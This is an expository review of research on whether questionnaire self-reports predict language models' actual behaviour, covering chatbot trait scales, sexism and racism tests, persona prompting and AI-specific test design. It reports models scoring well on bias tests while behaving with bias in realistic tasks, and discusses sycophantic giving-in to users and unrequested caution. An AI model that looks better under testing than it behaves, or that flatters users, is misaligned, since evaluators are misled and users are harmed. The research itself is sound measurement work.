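Behaviour is hard to measure too. If people who rate a model's replies often disagree about how cautious it is, even a perfectly accurate self-report will correlate only moderately with their ratings. Researchers can adjust for this with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 and that Hsu and colleagues applied to their students' scores. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not random error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. That square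 root is the highest correlation one could expect to observe.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a correlation of .40 between models' self-reported verbosity and human ratings of their verbosity. The questionnaire scores had a reliability of .994, but the ratings' reliability was only .31, which limits the expected correlation to √(.994 × .31), or about .56. Correcting for this unreliability gives a correlation of .40 / .56 = .71.

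The correction estimates what the correlation would be without random error, but it doesn't make the estimate more certain. The 95% interval for the .40 ran from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives −.32 to 1.25, and the upper end is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. A correlation near zero also stays small after correction, since dividing .10 by .70 gives .14.

### A questionnaire about how chatbots behave

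Earlier studies had found that models' scores on human personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, but this might have been because the items asked about topics such as parties and worries. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The items describe observable tendencies instead of feelings, avoid words like "always", and don't compare the model with others. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

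The 240 rating-scale items produced five factors: Responsiveness (adapting to the user), Deference (staying in scope and withholding judgement), Guardedness (refusing or treating requests with caution), Boldness (being original and opinionated) and Verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of help). Each factor's alpha was at least .930, and the factors replicated across the two halves of the runs. However, the confirmatory fit was very poor (CFI = .528) when Contreras required each item to load on a single factor.

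He then gave the models 20 everyday prompts, such as a request to explain the internet to a ten-year-old, and collected five replies per prompt from each model, 2,500 in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on all five factors, which gave a median of 37 ratings per model. Three language models also served as judges, each rating all 2,500 replies except those from its own company's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

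| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
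| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

The models' self-reports correlated .09 with human ratings on average (95% interval −.07 to .18). People and model judges agreed much better, at .51, so the models differed in ways observers could see. The mismatch on guardedness is the most informative because human ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

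Verbosity is a partial exception. The interval for its correlation includes zero, but when Contreras analysed each prompt separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts, and the average correlation was reliably above zero. The self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12), so they seem to reflect whether people find the extra material unnecessary rather than how long the response is.

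On Responsiveness, self-reports matched the model judges' ratings better than human ratings. The difference was just significant (p = .04) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. If the difference is real, models may share a learned idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the match with the model judges' ratings. With only model judges, this scale would have seemed to work quite well.

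With 25 models, the intervals for single factors extend roughly .35 to .45 either side of the estimate. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The prompts may also have given the models too few chances to show the relevant behaviour. On the four prompts meant to invite caution, self-reported Guardedness correlated .35 with human ratings, though that interval also includes zero. On the four meant to elicit Responsiveness, the correlation was −.42, but the ratings had almost no reliability.

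### Clear items on one-sided scales

These items avoid the main objections to giving models human questionnaires, since it makes sense to ask a chatbot whether it adds disclaimers. Yet the answers did not accurately predict the models' behavior. Contreras concludes that this gap comes from self-report in language models, not from concepts borrowed from humans.

Another possible cause is a habit of agreeing with items, which his scoring key doesn't cancel out. Within each factor, every retained item is scored in the same direction. Agreement raises the scores for Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity, while disagreement raises those for Responsiveness and Deference.

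Some items scored in the same direction are close to opposites. A model raises its Responsiveness score by rejecting both "I exercise my own judgment about what a user needs" and "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". A habit of rejecting statements would therefore produce a high score and a high alpha. Deference has a similar problem. A model scores high on it by disagreeing with 26 mostly flattering statements, including one about acknowledging errors directly, and all 25 models scored below 2.

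Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the alphas, and warns that Boldness and Verbosity should be read as scales with only forward-keyed items. The key suggests that the other three scales are also keyed in only one direction. But response bias can't explain everything, because only the three largest correlations between factor scores have the signs that a general habit of agreeing would produce, and the other seven are weak.

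The low average of .09 may therefore understate how well models could describe themselves on balanced scales. Verbosity fits this explanation, because nearly all of its items describe similar behaviour and it predicted the ratings best. The answer format also mattered. The models answered 60 scenario items by choosing the reply they would be most likely to give. These items covered the same 12 subjects as the rating-scale items, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways (average r = −.07).

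### Which replies a model favours

Another way to measure behaviour is to calculate the probability a model assigns to a particular reply. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* did this for eight open models, using 104 real requests for conversation or advice with five ready-made replies each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for instance, if agreeable people tended to rate it as similar to their own thinking.

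For each model, the researchers ranked the Big Five traits and ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, by the average log-probability the model gave to replies linked to them. They then compared these rankings with rankings from questionnaires. Long and short questionnaires produced similar rankings, with average rank correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. Rankings from questionnaires and replies agreed poorly, with average correlations between .11 and .31. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the design of the two methods does not rule out agreement.

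The models could usually recognise which construct a questionnaire item measured, but rarely which one a reply expressed. To test whether this recognition makes their answers consistent, the researchers rewrote 84 items to hide the construct. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the original Big Five items, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers on average. On the rewritten items, it explained 24%, compared with 9% expected by chance. The drop for values was smaller and less certain, from 53% to 43%. Agreement between questionnaires and replies improved on average after the rewriting.

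This is good evidence that recognisable wording makes models' answers more consistent. But people's answers might also be less consistent without it, because whether someone keeps a conversation going depends on more than one trait.

The probability measure also has weaknesses. A reply can be improbable because of its length or phrasing, whatever trait it expresses. The gap between questionnaires and replies remained when the researchers adjusted for length, but some effects of phrasing are harder to remove. The models' probabilities for replies linked to the same value were no more alike than chance would predict. Even in people's ratings of the same replies, the value explained only 8.4% of the variance, against 2.3% by chance, so a weak disposition in a model would be easy to miss. A ranking of five traits is also a coarse measure, and results for single models ranged from −.80 to .90.

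### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Mismeasuring a model's attitudes could do more damage than mismeasuring its extraversion, because a company might release a biased model after seeing a good score. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. For sexism, they counted gender-stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. For racism, they checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For morality, they examined the models' advice on everyday dilemmas.

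Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as 150 American participants did, but they were much less consistent when the order of the options was reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. The tests nonetheless correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (r = .47). Researchers often treat such correlations as evidence of validity.

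The correlations with behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that wrote more biased letters or housing recommendations tended to score better on the tests. Unreliable measurement pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't easily explain a strong negative correlation. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. On racism, larger models within a family tended to score better on the test but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

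These correlations are based on 16 models and a single task per attitude. They exclude one model that could not follow the task instructions. The sexism measure is also debatable. One letter by Gemini 2.5 Flash praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit", and such wording can disadvantage female candidates without reflecting the hostile beliefs that some of the test items describe. Even so, a low score on these tests is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

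### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree, and the researchers counted how often it gave in. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

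Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. GPT-4o reached 68% and the largest Qwen model 82%, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

The design made low figures for individual models likely. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, using repeated runs and adjusting for the temperature and system prompt. A questionnaire run and a card game in separate conversations share only the model and those settings, so random differences between questionnaire runs should not predict random differences between games, even if each model had a strong, lasting attitude to risk. Comparing models with one another is a better test of whether such attitudes exist.

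*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared self-reports with behaviour in 25 models on four traits. It turned questionnaire statements into scenarios, so the self-reports and the behaviour concerned the same things. A model's self-report often failed to predict how its behaviour ranked against that of the other models.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more favourable results from 11 models and four tasks. When the questions were specific and came in the same session as the task, the models' self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict human behaviour, and far better than Big Five scores did. For sycophancy, the link collapsed when the questions and the task came in separate sessions. A model with its earlier answer in context may simply act in line with it, as Shkolnikov's models did when they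 defended a randomly drawn choice. Self-reports would then help predict the rest of a conversation, but they would not be evidence of a lasting trait.

### When a prompted personality carries over

Prompting a model to take on a personality can change more than its questionnaire answers. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the prompted trait levels also showed up in social media posts the models wrote. Han and colleagues found much less effect outside questionnaires. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported Agreeableness, but only one of the three ways of writing the prompt clearly changed how often they gave in to users. Prompting for self-regulation had no clear effect on how they played the card game.

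The results conflict less when read in light of what each prompt implies for the task. An instruction to be outgoing is partly an instruction about how to write, so it leads directly to a cheerful post. An instruction to be self-disciplined implies less clearly how many cards to turn over. Agreeable people can also hold firm moral views, so a model playing an agreeable person need not give in on a moral dilemma.

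*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested personas defined by age, sex, education or politics. On the longer values questionnaire, the personas shifted the models' answers in much the same direction as real differences between such groups, with an average cosine of .60. The shifts in reply probabilities did not resemble the human differences (−.03). Judged by the questionnaire alone, the models would have seemed to portray these groups fairly well.

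### Faults in the behavioural measures

A low correlation counts against a questionnaire only if the behavioural measure is sound, and many such measures have the same kinds of faults as questionnaires. Response bias can distort choices between gambles just as it distorts ratings. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and "consult a doctor" as signs of refusal, but discarded the count because it correlated −.42 with human ratings of how guarded the models were. Models used as judges have biases too. Their ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with word count, while human ratings correlated .44.

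Scenarios can also mislead when the right action is obvious. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* describes a model that reports giving priority to other people's views, then advises against doing so when those views are harmful. Its self-description could still be accurate, because nobody would take it to cover harmful views. The researchers collected human judgements of each scenario so they could treat these cases separately.

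More ratings would reduce random error, just as more wordings do. Raising the reliability of the Verbosity ratings from .31 to .80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model instead of 37. The added ratings would also have to cover more prompts, since rating the same few replies again can't establish how a model behaves on other prompts.

### Building tests for AI from the start

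Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers stop giving models human tests and develop new ones for AI. Researchers would start with the behaviour they want to explain and propose constructs that might account for it. They would then write items for a defined population of models, calibrate them on a sample, select items using held-out data, and check whether the scores predict behaviour in the same population. Some human constructs, such as anxiety, might be meaningless for models, and some constructs that apply to models might have no human counterpart.

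The population is harder to define for models than for people. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few pretrained ones. Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on one generation may not suit the next. But researchers can intervene on models in ways they can't with people, for example by fixing the training data or asking the same model a question again with the options reordered.

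Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully without any theory of traits. They object only when people treat benchmark scores as measurements of something like intelligence. Someone choosing the least wordy of three chatbots, for example, doesn't need a construct and can just compare their replies.

Contreras carried out a good part of the proposal. He took his topics from research on chatbots, wrote items for models, held back half of the runs and tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. They mostly did not, so making a questionnaire's content specific to AI is not enough to make its scores predictive. But he derived his factors from models' self-reports rather than from differences in their behaviour. He also chose most of his behavioural prompts before he knew the factors and matched them to factors afterwards.

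Researchers could instead start with behaviour. They would collect replies to many prompts from many models, find the dimensions along which the replies differ, and only then look for a quicker test that predicts where a model's replies to new prompts fall on those dimensions. That test might be a balanced questionnaire, a set of scenarios or a small sample of rated replies. Jung and colleagues similarly recommend behavioural tests that resemble real use and are still based on psychological theory.

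*Your LLM, Your Style* measures behaviour instead of self-reports. It uses established human traits only to choose a wide enough range of situations, and it reports a profile of behavioural patterns rather than Big Five scores. It also notes that a factor structure depends on which adjectives researchers choose to analyse. The choice of prompts would matter in the same way. If half the prompts were borderline requests, caution would look like one of the main ways models differ, even if it hardly mattered in ordinary use.
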